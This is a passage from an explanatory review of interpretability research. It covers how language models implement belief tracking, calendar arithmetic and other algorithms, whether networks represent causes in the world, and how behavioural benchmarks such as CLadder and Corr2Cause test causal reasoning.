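The published pseudocode also has no rule for a question that matches neither drink, such as what Bob believes the cup contains, so it doesn't explain how the model arrives at "unknown". In these stories, nobody changes what is in a container after someone has filled it, so a character either has a true belief about the contents or has none. Steps 1 to 5 would work just as well for the question "What did Carla put in the cup?" The evidence is therefore stronger for how the model links characters, objects and drinks than for how it represents a belief that differs from reality.

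Prakash and colleagues also ran some of the tests on BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories that includes false beliefs. The results were similar: the ID of the right answer appeared at the last token in layers 33 to 51, almost the same range as before. However, the model stored this information in a different subspace, so the same algorithm can need a new alignment map for a new kind of story. When the team swapped whole vectors in the two other models, they saw the same pattern as in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, but they lacked the computing power to test subspaces in those models.

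### Adding months in base ten

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They found that it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than starting at August and moving six steps around a circle of months. The circular method was plausible because language models arrange the months in a circle, much as they do the days of the week. Small transformers trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, also compute with circles.

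Llama's mistakes already suggest something like this. With steps of up to 24 months, it was right every time when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of the time when it was larger. If Llama found the answer by moving around a circle, both cases should be equally easy.

Feucht and colleagues then used DAS to look for the starting month, the number of months to add, and the result. They did the same for days of the week, hours on a 24-hour clock, and ordinary sums such as "6+8=". Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap either the starting point or the number to add at the last token, with an IIA of 93% to 99% for months, days and hours. Right after that MLP, the IIA for the starting month dropped by about 80 points, and they could now swap the result, with an IIA of 85% for months, 94% for hours and 98% for days. These scores show where Llama combines the two inputs, but they fit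 addition and rotation equally well.

Copying results between different tasks can distinguish the two hypotheses. If Llama stores 14 on the way to February, then copying the result from the question about August into an unrelated sum should make it answer "14". This worked for over 60% of the months questions, counting answers that were too high by exactly 100, such as 114. Llama also gave different numbers for 9 and 21, which both mean September. It would have given the same number for both if it had only moved around a circle of twelve months. In the other direction, copying the result of "6+8=" into a months question should produce "February", and such swaps succeeded about as often as Llama normally gets comparable months right. The success rate was at least 40% for all three calendar and clock tasks.

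Llama does use circles for this addition, but they have the wrong periods for a calendar. A number n has a position on a circle with period T, given by

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)).

The numbers 2 and 14 have the same position on a circle with period 12, but on a circle with period 10, 2 is two tenths of the way round and 14 is four tenths. Probes trained only on ordinary sums found circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the first three also appeared clearly in the other tasks. One can add two numbers by adding their angles on each circle separately, without carrying between digits. This may be why no method clearly isolated a carry variable in the same model.

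Probes find the circle of months at the starting month's token throughout the network, but at the last token it appears only around layers 22 to 25, after Llama has computed the sum. This is another example of a probe finding a structure that the network doesn't use for the step being studied.

Feucht and colleagues traced the sum to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP in layer 18. Each neuron belongs to one of the circles. Setting these neurons to zero lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero lowered it only to 86%. A common problem with ablation is that it can lower accuracy just by putting the network in an unnatural state. The second test makes this a less likely explanation for the drop to 24%.

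Their steering experiment is weaker evidence than the swaps between tasks. They set the position on each circle to that of a chosen number, and on average the answer changed to the matching month, day or hour. But the method largely failed on some prompts, and they had to make the circles ten times their normal size. Activations this far from their natural values could work through a hidden pathway.

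The days of the week fit less well than months and hours. The swap results fit only if Monday counted as 5, whereas steering worked best if Saturday counted as 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues chose these numberings after seeing the results, and say they don't understand how Llama numbers the days. They also don't explain how the model turns 14 into February, and they didn't test other models or questions that count backwards.

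### Hypotheses that fit only some inputs

The swaps from months to sums failed more than a third of the time. A failure rate like this could mean that the hypothesis is roughly right everywhere, or that it is exactly right on some inputs and wrong on others. Researchers can distinguish these cases by drawing a graph of the inputs and connecting two of them if swaps between them succeed in both directions. The 2021 experiments on sentence pairs accepted only fully connected groups, so a single failed swap could exclude an input. Two newer methods tolerate some failures.

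#### Combining several algorithms

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) use different algorithms to explain how a network handles different inputs. They trained the smallest GPT-2 to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. DAS could isolate each number separately up to layer 4, but only the final sum by layer 11. In the layers between, no partial sum fitted all the inputs.

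A combined causal model contains the variables of several algorithms, plus a rule that activates one algorithm's variables for each input and leaves the others empty. In one illustration, the network stores X + Y if X is at most 3, Y + Z if X is from 4 to 6, and X + Y + Z if X is larger. With (2, 5, 4) as the base input and (3, 1, 6) as the source, both inputs activate the variable for X + Y, so replacing the base's value with the source's should give 3 + 1 + 4 = 8. The input (8, 5, 4) has no value for that variable because its X is greater than 6.

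In the experiments, a program writes this rule. For each algorithm, it ranks the inputs by how well their swaps succeed and adds them to a group until the next one would push the group's IIA below a chosen threshold. It assigns the largest group to the corresponding algorithm, then repeats the process with the remaining inputs. Any inputs left over go to a trivial model that stores only the final answer, which always fits but explains nothing. Pîslar and colleagues call the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model the strength of the hypothesis. A higher threshold gives a more accurate hypothesis but usually a weaker one.

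Combined causal models covered more inputs than single ones at interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) thresholds of 90% and above. In a second task, the network evaluated logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", with 64 possible inputs. At an IIA threshold of 100%, single models covered at most about half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. At a threshold of 80%, every model covered all the inputs, so combining them made no difference.

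Some of this coverage is possible even if the swap has no effect on the network. A yes-or-no variable has the same value on half of the 64 inputs, and swapping it among those inputs shouldn't change any answer. A swap with no effect would therefore cover 50% of the inputs with one variable, and 75% with two, at a perfect IIA. The combination that covered 88% did better than this baseline, but the one that covered 75% did not.

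#### Sorting inputs into buckets

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of graph in *Bucketing the Good Apples* to diagnose a single hypothesis. Among inputs that the network answers correctly, they look for a large group, called a bucket, in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected. They then compare the inputs inside and outside the bucket and train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs in it.

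The first test used the smallest GPT-2, trained to answer yes if conditions 1 and 2 both hold, or if condition 3 holds. DAS found a place in layer 7 that seemed to store the final answer, with an IIA of 78%. But conditions 1 and 2 never held together in the bucket, so the answer there depended only on condition 3. This suggests that the place stored only whether condition 3 held. If the three conditions are independent and each holds half the time, such a place would score 81%, which is close to the observed 78% and supports this interpretation.

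Li and colleagues then made "conditions 1 and 2 both hold" a separate variable, repeated the process, and found condition 1 in an earlier layer. The result was the rule as stated above rather than the equivalent rule "1 or 3, and also 2 or 3". They had used the failures of a bad hypothesis to build a better one, although they already knew which conditions to look for.

Their second case is about how a model finds an item by its position, as in the belief stories but with ten people instead of two. The prompt lists ten events, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and asks who filled a cup. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, which has two billion parameters, answers more than 98% of these questions correctly. The hypothesis is that the model stores the position of the relevant event and uses that position to retrieve the name. Only 24% of input pairs passed the swaps in both directions. The bucket contained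 mostly questions about the first three events and the last one, and the hypothesis failed for events in the middle. Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found this pattern by hand in 2025. On new inputs selected by a rule based on these four positions, the hypothesis had an IIA of 90%. On inputs selected by a classifier that used the model's internal features, it reached 98%. The evidence for ordering IDs in stories with two characters may therefore not carry over to longer lists.

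The third case looks similar but is much less informative. Li and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for a subspace that represents the language spoken in a city, separately from facts such as its country. The IIA on new inputs was only 14%. They did find one bucket of English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%, but if every city in a bucket has the same language, a subspace with no effect would also score highly. They conclude that the subspace doesn't represent language in general.

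#### What a partial claim means

The claim "the network implements this algorithm on these inputs" is useful only if someone can identify the inputs without running the swaps. The inputs could be described as "the first three events and the last", for example, but not as a list of those whose swaps happened to succeed. The variable must also take different values within the group, because swapping identical values tests nothing. Even then, the claim covers only swaps between inputs in the group, so the algorithm can't be used to predict the result of a swap that takes its value from an input outside it.

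A partial fit also has two possible explanations. The network may use different methods for different inputs, which is how Pîslar and colleagues interpret the middle layers of their addition network. Or it may use a single method that the hypothesis describes incompletely. In the task with three conditions, "the answer equals condition 3" fitted some inputs because it was one branch of a rule that fitted them all. It makes sense to look for such a rule before concluding that the network uses several methods.

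### Predicting success on new inputs

If a network gets its answers by a known mechanism, checking whether that mechanism is operating on a new input should help predict whether the answer will be right. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with five tasks: the price comparison from the Alpaca study, choosing the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John, recalling facts about things such as cities, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and following an instruction in a task called UnlearnHP. For each task, they changed the prompts in two ways that shouldn't affect the right answer but made the model less accurate.

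The main method, counterfactual simulation, copies the causal variable from the new input (the source) into several inputs that the model is known to answer correctly (the bases), then checks whether the outputs match the algorithm's predictions. If most of them do, the model has probably computed the variable in its usual way, and the method predicts that the model's answer to the new input is correct. Value probing, which takes less compute, trains a classifier to read the variable's value and treats a confident reading as a sign of a correct answer.

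Huang and colleagues used two kinds of baseline. One was the model's confidence, measured by the probability it gives its own output. The other was a probe trained to tell correct answers from wrong ones using the activations at the prompt's last token. They also trained such a probe on the activations that represent the causal variable.

They scored each method by AUC-ROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows six of the ten changed settings. It lists only the best of four versions of the confidence baseline, which favors that baseline.

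| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after | Confidence | Probe, last token | Probe, causal variable | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, new currency format | 96%, 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.856 |
| Names, another language | 98%, 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.997 |
| Facts, another language | 90%, 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.910 | 0.939 |
| Facts, new examples in the prompt | 90%, 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
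| Exam questions, distracting text added | 65%, 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP, reworded prompt | 97%, 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten settings. Huang and colleagues put its average improvement over earlier methods at 13.84%. Its advantage was mostly in the new settings. On ordinary price comparisons, the last-token probe scored 0.955 and simulation 0.907, but the probe dropped to 0.627 when the currency format changed. The probe had evidently learned something that correlated with correct answers in the original prompts but not in the changed ones.

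The results were weaker where researchers knew less about the mechanism. The exam questions range from law to algebra and share little except their multiple-choice format. The hypothesised algorithm describes only how the model selects an option, not how it works out which one is right. On the original exam questions, simulation scored 0.785, slightly below confidence at 0.810. Value probing was unreliable, scoring 0.652 on facts with new examples and 0.611 on names in another language.

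Simulation's results also depend on how the outputs are compared. Extracting the answer from the text works better than comparing the first few tokens, but it requires knowing what an answer looks like. When Huang and colleagues compared only the first tokens, simulation's score dropped to 0.624 on prices with the new currency format and 0.655 on the reworded UnlearnHP prompts. Simulation is also slow, because every prediction needs a separate run for each base input.

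Alignment maps with a higher IIA generally gave better predictions, with the AUC-ROC on the original prompts rising until IIA came close to 100%. But some variables in early layers had a high IIA and still predicted poorly in the new settings. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is right. The months questions show how this can happen. On questions that Llama got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", swapping the result into an ordinary sum still revealed the right total in 63% of cases. Llama made the mistake later, when it converted the number to a month, so a test of whether it had computed the sum would have predicted a correct answer to many of those questions.

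## Whether a network represents causes in the world

When researchers show that a network implements a causal model, the causes are inside the network. In the equality network, the neurons that stand for "the first pair matches" affect the output, but nothing in the network stands for a cause. Its inputs are pairs of objects, and a match between two objects doesn't cause anything. Similarly, the starting month and the number of months to add both affect Llama's answer, but the starting month doesn't cause the later month. The stories about beliefs do involve causes, since pouring coffee fills a cup, but the swaps tested how the model links characters, objects and drinks, not whether it represents pouring as a cause.

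People who ask whether a language model has a "causal model" often want to know whether it represents what causes what in some domain, such as which diseases produce which symptoms. In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) distinguish "within-model causality", the causal structure of the network's own computation, from "behind-data causality", information about causes outside the network that the network represents and uses.

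Some experiments can't show whether a network represents causes in the world or has only learned the patterns it needs for prediction. Suppose each token in a training text depends only on the token three places earlier. A network that predicts this text well will attend to the token three places back, so its attention pattern matches the process that produced the text. But it needs that pattern to find the right token, whether or not it represents anything as a cause.

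### When an activation represents a causal link

Geiger and colleagues applied to the equality network an account of representation from Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). Harding offers the account's three conditions (information, use and the possibility of error) as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition.

The possibility of error matters because researchers want to explain failures as well as successes. If BERT rejects the grammatical sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", one explanation is that it misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. This makes sense only if an activation can represent a part of speech that the word doesn't have.

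We can apply the conditions to a causal link using a hypothetical network that answers questions about many machines, each with its own wiring. One of the network's activations supposedly stands for "in this machine, the switch controls the lamp".

- **Information:** the activation differs between machines in which the switch controls the lamp and machines in which it doesn't.
- **Use:** the network's answers about the lamp depend on this activation.
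- **Possible error:** the activation can have the value for "controls" when the machine's switch does nothing, and the network then wrongly predicts that flipping the switch will light the lamp.

The use condition has to be stricter for a causal link. Suppose the switch also controls a buzzer, so the lamp and the buzzer always come on together. An activation that stands for this correlation would help the network predict the buzzer from the sight of the lamp, but unscrewing the lamp doesn't silence the buzzer. An activation represents a causal link rather than a correlation only if the network uses it differently when someone sees a variable's value than when someone sets it.

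*Representation in large language models* (2025) has similar conditions for information and use but no error condition, on the grounds that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. It is also hard to say what counts as an error. *Use and usability* (2026) discusses a system that responds both to faces and to objects that look like faces. Its response carries information about both, so responding to a face-like object is an error only if we assume that the system's task is to detect faces.

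Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, report the view that training a network for a task gives its internal states functions, much as selection does in biology. They add that any network that compresses its training data efficiently will have internal variables that correlate with those of the process behind the data, so correlation alone is not enough for representation. The condition that a representation can be wrong suggests a good experiment, which is to set an activation to a wrong value and see whether the network makes the matching mistake.

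A network might represent a state of its domain ("the lamp is on"), a rule of change ("flipping the switch turns the lamp on"), or a causal graph, which shows which variables affect which others. A network can also follow a rule without representing it in its activations. For example, the equality network compares its two intermediate results on every input, but this rule is in its weights and no activation represents it. An activation can carry information about a rule only if the rule varies, so an experiment to test whether a network represents rules must include domains with different rules.

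### Board games and mazes

The best-known experiment on world models used Othello, a board game in which a player traps a line of the opponent's discs and flips them. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style network to predict legal next moves from the moves so far. According to *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), this and later work found that the network's activations contained a linear representation of the board, and that when researchers changed it, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards outside the training distribution.

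These results satisfy all three conditions for the state of the board. Changing the board and reading off the legal moves tests how the network gets from a position to its legal moves. It doesn't test whether any activation represents the rule that trapped discs flip, and none needs to, because that rule is the same in every game. Richens and Everitt's claim that the network's representation works "much like a causal model" therefore goes further than the experiment.

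*A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) takes a different approach to Othello and chess. It interprets the network's attention as a causal model in which each token is a weighted sum of other tokens plus noise, and uses statistical tests of independence to recover a graph for each sequence. Where the network makes illegal moves, the method finds no such structure. But the variables in this graph are tokens, so the graph describes causality within the model, or how the network relates one move to another. That a researcher can derive the graph from the attention doesn't show that the network has a variable for any of the graph's arrows.

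The title of Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, also mentions causes. The prompt lists the connections between neighbouring cells of a maze, with a semicolon after each, then gives a start and a target. The network outputs the path cell by cell. Spies and colleagues studied two networks, nicknamed Stan and Terry, with about 19 million parameters each. Stan solved 96.6% of mazes and Terry solved 94.3%.

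In the first layer of both networks, some attention heads copy information about the two cells in a connection to the semicolon that follows. Sparse autoencoders trained on the activations after that layer found features for individual connections. Terry had one feature for each connection. Stan used two, one specific to the connection and a general one for semicolons, which may be why earlier attempts to intervene along a single direction failed in networks of this kind.

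Spies and colleagues then switched features on or off at every semicolon, using 200 mazes for each connection, and checked whether the path changed as if the connection had appeared or disappeared. Switching a connection on worked better than switching one off. For Stan, switching on worked in 35% of cases, but switching off never worked because a maze with a connection to remove has a longer prompt than Stan could handle. Stan could still sometimes use an extra connection added only in its activations.

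So the features carry information about the maze, the networks use it, and a false connection can produce a path that is wrong for the real maze. However, a connection's feature is normally active only at its own semicolon. Switching it on at every semicolon puts the network in an unnatural state, which could activate a hidden pathway.

The features represent the layout of the maze, which is a state. "Causal" in the title means that the features affect the output, following Millière and Buckner's definition of a world model as a "structure-preserving, causally efficacious" representation. The experiments can't separate "these cells are connected" from "a step this way leads there", because the networks only output paths and never have to predict what happens when someone walks into a wall. One could still argue that the features also represent a rule of change, since the connections determine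 which steps are possible and differ from maze to maze. But a map of cells is not a causal graph, because a connection between two cells doesn't make one the cause of the other.

### Inferring a cause from its effects

Mohammadpour and Franke designed an experiment to separate the two kinds of causality. Their training text consists of groups of three symbols, one for a cause and one for each of its two effects. The cause and its effects are each either plus or minus, and each effect matches the cause with probability p. The experiment uses three sets of symbols, called contexts, with p equal to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 respectively. The symbols in each group appear in random order, so a symbol's position does not indicate its causal role.

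Suppose p is 0.8 and the network has seen one effect, a plus. The odds that the cause is also a plus are then 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. If the second effect is also a plus, the odds are 16 to 1, or about 94%. If it is a minus, the two effects cancel out and the odds are even. Each plus adds log(p/(1 − p)) to the log odds, and each minus subtracts it.

Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 tiny transformers, each with 4,051 parameters. For one context, a network's training data left out examples where the cause came after both effects. The network could still predict the cause in such cases, but it was underconfident when the effects agreed. The networks' activations along one direction showed which way the evidence pointed, with a value near zero if the effects disagreed. The final normalisation step then scaled this value up according to how many effects had appeared in the input.

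To test whether the networks use this direction, Mohammadpour and Franke moved the activations along it after a single effect and read two predictions, one for the cause and one for the other effect. If the cause is a plus with probability q, the other effect should be a plus with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

With p at 0.8, raising q from 0.5 to 0.8 should raise the second probability from 0.5 to 0.68. The two predictions changed together approximately as this formula requires, which is a stricter test than changing a single output.

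This is good evidence that the networks represent how likely each value of the unseen variable is, but not that they represent the variable as a cause. The training text contains no interventions, and a chain in which one supposed effect causes the unseen variable, which then causes the other effect, would produce exactly the same text. The networks therefore had no way to learn the direction of causation. Mohammadpour and Franke acknowledge that nothing in this set-up could reveal the variable's precise causal role.

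### A network trained on text about causal models

The closest evidence for a represented causal graph is from Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*. They invented a simple language about causal models with four variables, V1 to V4. The mechanism of each variable is

Vj = Uj + wjj + the sum of wij × Vi over all earlier variables Vi.

Uj is random noise, wjj is a constant, and wij is the link from Vi to Vj. Each of the ten weights is −1, 0 or 1, and a link of 0 means Vi has no direct effect on Vj. This gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 causal models, each with an arbitrary four-letter name.

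The training text has two kinds of string. A data string contains a model's name, up to two interventions, and one noisy sample of the variables under those interventions. An inference string contains the name, one or two observations and up to two interventions, followed by the counterfactual value each variable would have had under those interventions, given the observations.

For example, suppose V2 = U2 + 1 + V1, and we observe that V1 is 2 and V2 is 3.4. The noise U2 must have been 0.4. If V1 had been −1, V2 would have been 0.4 + 1 − 1 = 0.4. If there were no link from V1 to V2, the same observation would mean that U2 was 2.4, and V2 would have stayed at 3.4, so the right answer depends on whether the link exists.

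Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained a 12-layer transformer to predict the next token in this text. For 1,000 of the causal models, it saw only data strings. When they asked it counterfactual questions about those models, the average error in the predicted mean was 0.016, compared with 2.237 for a baseline that always gives the average answer. The error for the other models was 0.017. The network can't have memorised the answers for the 1,000 models, so it must have learned their weights from the data strings and applied a method of inference it had learned from the other models.

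They present this as a reply to Pearl's argument that networks trained to predict passively received data can learn only associations. Text that a network receives passively can still describe interventions, as when Alice eats a cake in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* to find out whether it will make her grow. The result is compatible with the theorem that data from one level of Pearl's hierarchy leave higher levels undetermined, because the network was also shown interventions and worked counterfactual answers for other models, and all the models had the same linear form.

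The direction of causation was also fixed, since V1 can affect V2 in some of the models but V2 never affects V1. The network had to discover which links exist and whether they are positive or negative, but not which way they point. With the order known and no hidden common causes, observational data alone would have been enough to work out the weights.

#### Reading and changing the graph

Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained linear probes to predict each weight of a causal model from the network's activations at the last letter of the model's name. They tested the probes on 1,000 causal models that were not used to train them. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. The table gives the accuracy for each link in the layer where the probe was most accurate.

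| Link | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| V1 to V2 | 76% |
| V1 to V3 | 67% |
| V1 to V4 | 65% |
| V2 to V3 | 77% |
| V2 to V4 | 66% |
| V3 to V4 | 69% |

For the constants, the best accuracy ranged from 50% for V4 to 100% for V1. The network's answers are nearly perfect, so it must have better information about the links than these probes found. It may store some of it non-linearly, or retrieve it only at later tokens.

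To test whether the network uses the information the probes decode, they took a causal model with no link from V1 to V2 and adjusted the activations in layer 3 by gradient descent until the probe's output for that link was 1. The question included observed values for V1 and V4 and an intervention on V3, so the answers for V1 and V3 should stay the same, while those for V2 and possibly V4 should change. After the adjustment, the network's answers matched the correct answers for a causal model with the new link.

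This is the kind of error that Harding's third condition requires. The activations stood for a link that the named model doesn't have, and the network gave answers that were wrong for that model but right for the altered one. The network also meets the stricter use condition, because it correctly answers questions that mix observations with interventions. If the result holds across many links and questions, the network represents a causal graph and not just a state.

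The single worked example is weaker evidence than the behaviour. In layer 3, the probe for the link from V1 to V2 was right only 40% of the time. If Butkus and Kriegeskorte used this probe, it is odd that it could guide such a precise change, and gradient descent may have found activations that the network never produces by itself. Swapping activations between two causal models that differ in one link would be a more natural test. In the NeurIPS version of the paper, they conclude that statistical prediction may be enough for internal causal models to emerge. The behaviour supports that conclusion well for this small language, but ordinary text doesn't label its causal models or state the exact answers to counterfactual questions.

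### What robust behaviour implies

Richens and Everitt consider only the behaviour of an agent, meaning anything that makes decisions to get a high score. They prove that any agent that makes good decisions across a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received some treatment, and who must judge their risk without any chance to learn there by trial and error.

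An agent's decisions can reveal its causal model. Suppose clouds sometimes bring rain, and an agent decides whether to carry an umbrella. It scores a point if it carries the umbrella in the rain or leaves it at home on a dry day, so it should carry the umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not. We then tell the agent that someone will make it rain with probability m, and otherwise leave the weather alone. If the natural chance of rain is r, the total chance is m + (1 − m)r. An agent that starts carrying the umbrella when m reaches 37.5% must be treating r as 20%. We can repeat this while forcing the clouds to be present or absent.

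| Clouds | Value of m at which the decision changes | Implied natural chance of rain |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 37.5% | 20% |
| Forced to be present | 16.7% | 40% |
| Forced to be absent | 50% | 0% |

Forcing the clouds changes the chance of rain, so clouds affect rain. If rain caused clouds instead, the chance of rain would have stayed at 20%. Clouds must also be present half the time, because half of 40% is 20%. We have recovered the whole causal model by observing only whether the agent carries an umbrella.

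#### The theorem and its assumptions

In general, if an agent makes the best possible decision under every such change, its decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect the score. If its score can fall short of the best by a small amount δ, they determine an approximate causal model, with errors that grow in proportion to δ and perhaps without some weak links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make nearly optimal decisions. The theorem depends on these assumptions:

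- The agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather. This includes classification but excludes most tasks in which an agent acts in several steps. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that extends the result to tasks where decisions do affect the environment.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves. Otherwise an agent could always do the same thing and learn nothing.
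- The agent does well under all local interventions and random mixtures of them, on every variable in the environment, including those it can't observe. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, for example by fixing its value or turning every yes into a no.
- The agent knows which change has taken place. This makes its task easier, so an agent that does equally well without being told must also have learned the causal model.
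- The variables include all common causes, and their probabilities aren't so finely balanced that a variable's effects on the average score cancel out.

#### Why it doesn't locate the model

The proof uses only the agent's decisions, so it doesn't show where or how the agent stores the causal model. Richens and Everitt say that the agent's policy, its rule for choosing decisions, is "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model. Someone who knows the policy can answer any question about interventions that they could answer with the causal model.

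An agent could meet this standard without any internal state that represents "clouds affect rain". It might consult a table that lists the value of m at which to change its decision, with one entry for every way of forcing the clouds. We could calculate the causal model from the table, as we did above. As with the lookup table for hierarchical equality, only interventions on the agent's internals, like the one Butkus and Kriegeskorte made on their network, could distinguish this agent from one that represents the link between clouds and rain.

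The theorem also doesn't show that any existing language model has a causal model of the world. That would require evidence that the language model performs well under all the interventions in question. Richens and Everitt add that training for a high score may not be enough to produce an agent that does. If the training data don't determine the causal model, no agent can learn it from those data.

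Some practical methods also recover a causal graph from a network without showing that the network represents one. *Your Autoregressive Model Already Knows the Causal Graph* (Math and Lienhart, 2026) uses a trained next-token predictor to find causal links in a single sequence of events, such as fault reports from a vehicle. The method relies on a good predictor having learned which events are independent of each other given the rest. As with the umbrella, an analyst can calculate the graph from the predictor's behavior, even if no variable inside the predictor stands for any of the graph's links.

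## Testing causal understanding by behaviour and by internal evidence

Most tests of whether a language model understands causes use only its answers. CLadder, from 2023, has about 10,000 yes-or-no questions covering all three of Pearl's levels. For a story about smoking, tar and cancer, the questions might be whether cancer is more common among smokers (association), whether smoking makes cancer more likely (intervention), and whether a smoker with cancer would have stayed healthy without smoking (counterfactual). *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) explains that a program computes each correct CLadder answer from a causal graph, and a template turns the question into English.

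*Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) reproduces one of CLadder's intervention questions. Among patients not assigned a drug, 71% have low cholesterol and 48% have a sister, compared with 76% and 8% among patients assigned the drug. Will having a sister increase the chance of low cholesterol?

The story is absurd, but its question has an answer if assignment affects cholesterol only by changing who has a sister and shares no cause with cholesterol. Assignment raises the share of people with low cholesterol by 5 points and lowers the share with a sister by 40 points. The standard estimate of the effect of having a sister on the chance of low cholesterol is 5/(−40), or −12.5 percentage points, so the answer is no. Someone who ignored the numbers and knew that sisters don't improve cholesterol would also say no.

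*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a benchmark, Corr2Cause, whose variables are named only by letters to keep such knowledge out. One item describes three variables with no hidden causes. A correlates with C, B correlates with C, and A is independent of B. The task is to judge whether it follows that A directly affects C.

A does cause C, because if C caused A instead, whatever links B to C would also link B to A, and A and B would be correlated, which they are not. But if there are only two variables and they correlate, the first doesn't necessarily affect the second, because the second might affect the first. To label the items, Jin and colleagues generated 6,325 causal graphs with two to six variables and grouped those that imply the same correlations. A conclusion is valid only if it is true of every graph in the group.

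Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CLEAR*, give the model a causal graph and ask about its properties. For example, the model may have to find a backdoor path, which connects two variables and starts with an arrow into the supposed cause. They list four things that a model should do if it understands causal graphs:

- score better than random guessing
- do about equally well when the same question comes in a different form, such as "how many" instead of yes or no
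- use a definition correctly when the prompt supplies one
- do no better on a task than on the simpler tasks it depends on

The last criterion is the most useful for detecting shortcuts, because a model that can do the harder task but not the easier one is probably using a shortcut on the harder one. But many of CLEAR's 20 tasks need only rules about arrows between letters, so a model could pass them without connecting an arrow to anything that happens when someone intervenes.

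### Old scores and newer models

The original scores were low. GPT-4 got 62% on CLadder, where guessing gives about 50%. It got 60.5% on CLEAR, while the five other models scored around 40%. Most of the six models did better on some CLEAR tasks than on the prerequisites for those tasks. On Corr2Cause, GPT-4 was right 65% of the time, but a model that always answered "invalid" would have been right 85% of the time. Jin and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's "valid" answers that are right with the share of valid conclusions it finds. GPT-4 scored 29 out of 100, and random guessing scored 20.

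After fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task), the best model, RoBERTa-Large, reached an F1 score of 95 on Corr2Cause. Its score fell to 68 when Jin and colleagues reversed the alphabet, so that A, B and C became Z, Y and X, and to 55 when they reworded the conclusions. Neither change affects the causal problem, so the model must have relied partly on the wording.

Yu and Zhou made a similar change to CLadder, replacing variable names with placeholders such as X1. They tested nine large models from 2024 to 2026 and required one-word answers. The table shows accuracy on intervention questions for four of the models.

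| Model | Real names | Placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70.6% | 60.8% |
| Hermes-3-405B | 66.0% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 63.8% | 58.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.6% | 50.8% |
| Average of all nine | 64.2% | 57.5% |

Yu and Zhou conclude that the models rely on familiar words, but the drop is weak evidence for this. In the cholesterol question, the procedure replaced "having" but not "sister", producing "Will X3 a sister increase the chance of low X2?" The two other examples they print are also garbled. None of the three states the causal graph, so if the models saw the questions in this form, the names were the only clue to it. Even a good causal reasoner would then have needed the names.

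Yu and Zhou also point out that placeholders made no difference to association questions. But the five smaller models they used for that comparison scored only 51% on those questions with real names, which is close to chance, so placeholders could hardly have lowered their scores. CLadder's own questions with made-up words are better evidence because their wording is intact. Two of the five smaller models gave the same answer to nearly all the intervention questions of this kind, and the other three scored near chance.

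A model that must answer in one word can't write down a calculation like 5/(−40). DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing first, scored only 3 points lower on CLadder without the names, although about a fifth of its outputs contained no usable answer. In *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models*, errors increased with the complexity of the causal paths for every model except o1, which also reasons at length before answering. Prompting also helps. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) led five models through the steps of a causal discovery algorithm, one question at a time. The models' results on Corr2Cause improved, and the improvement persisted with new variable names and paraphrases.

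The strongest recent result is from *CausalDS* (2026), which tests models on causal problems in data science. GPT-6 had a pass rate of 96%, and the next three models had rates between 73% and 79%. The paper's second ranking puts GLM 5.3 first and GPT-6 Astra fourth, so the order depends on the test. Scores from 2023 are a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

### Causal parrots

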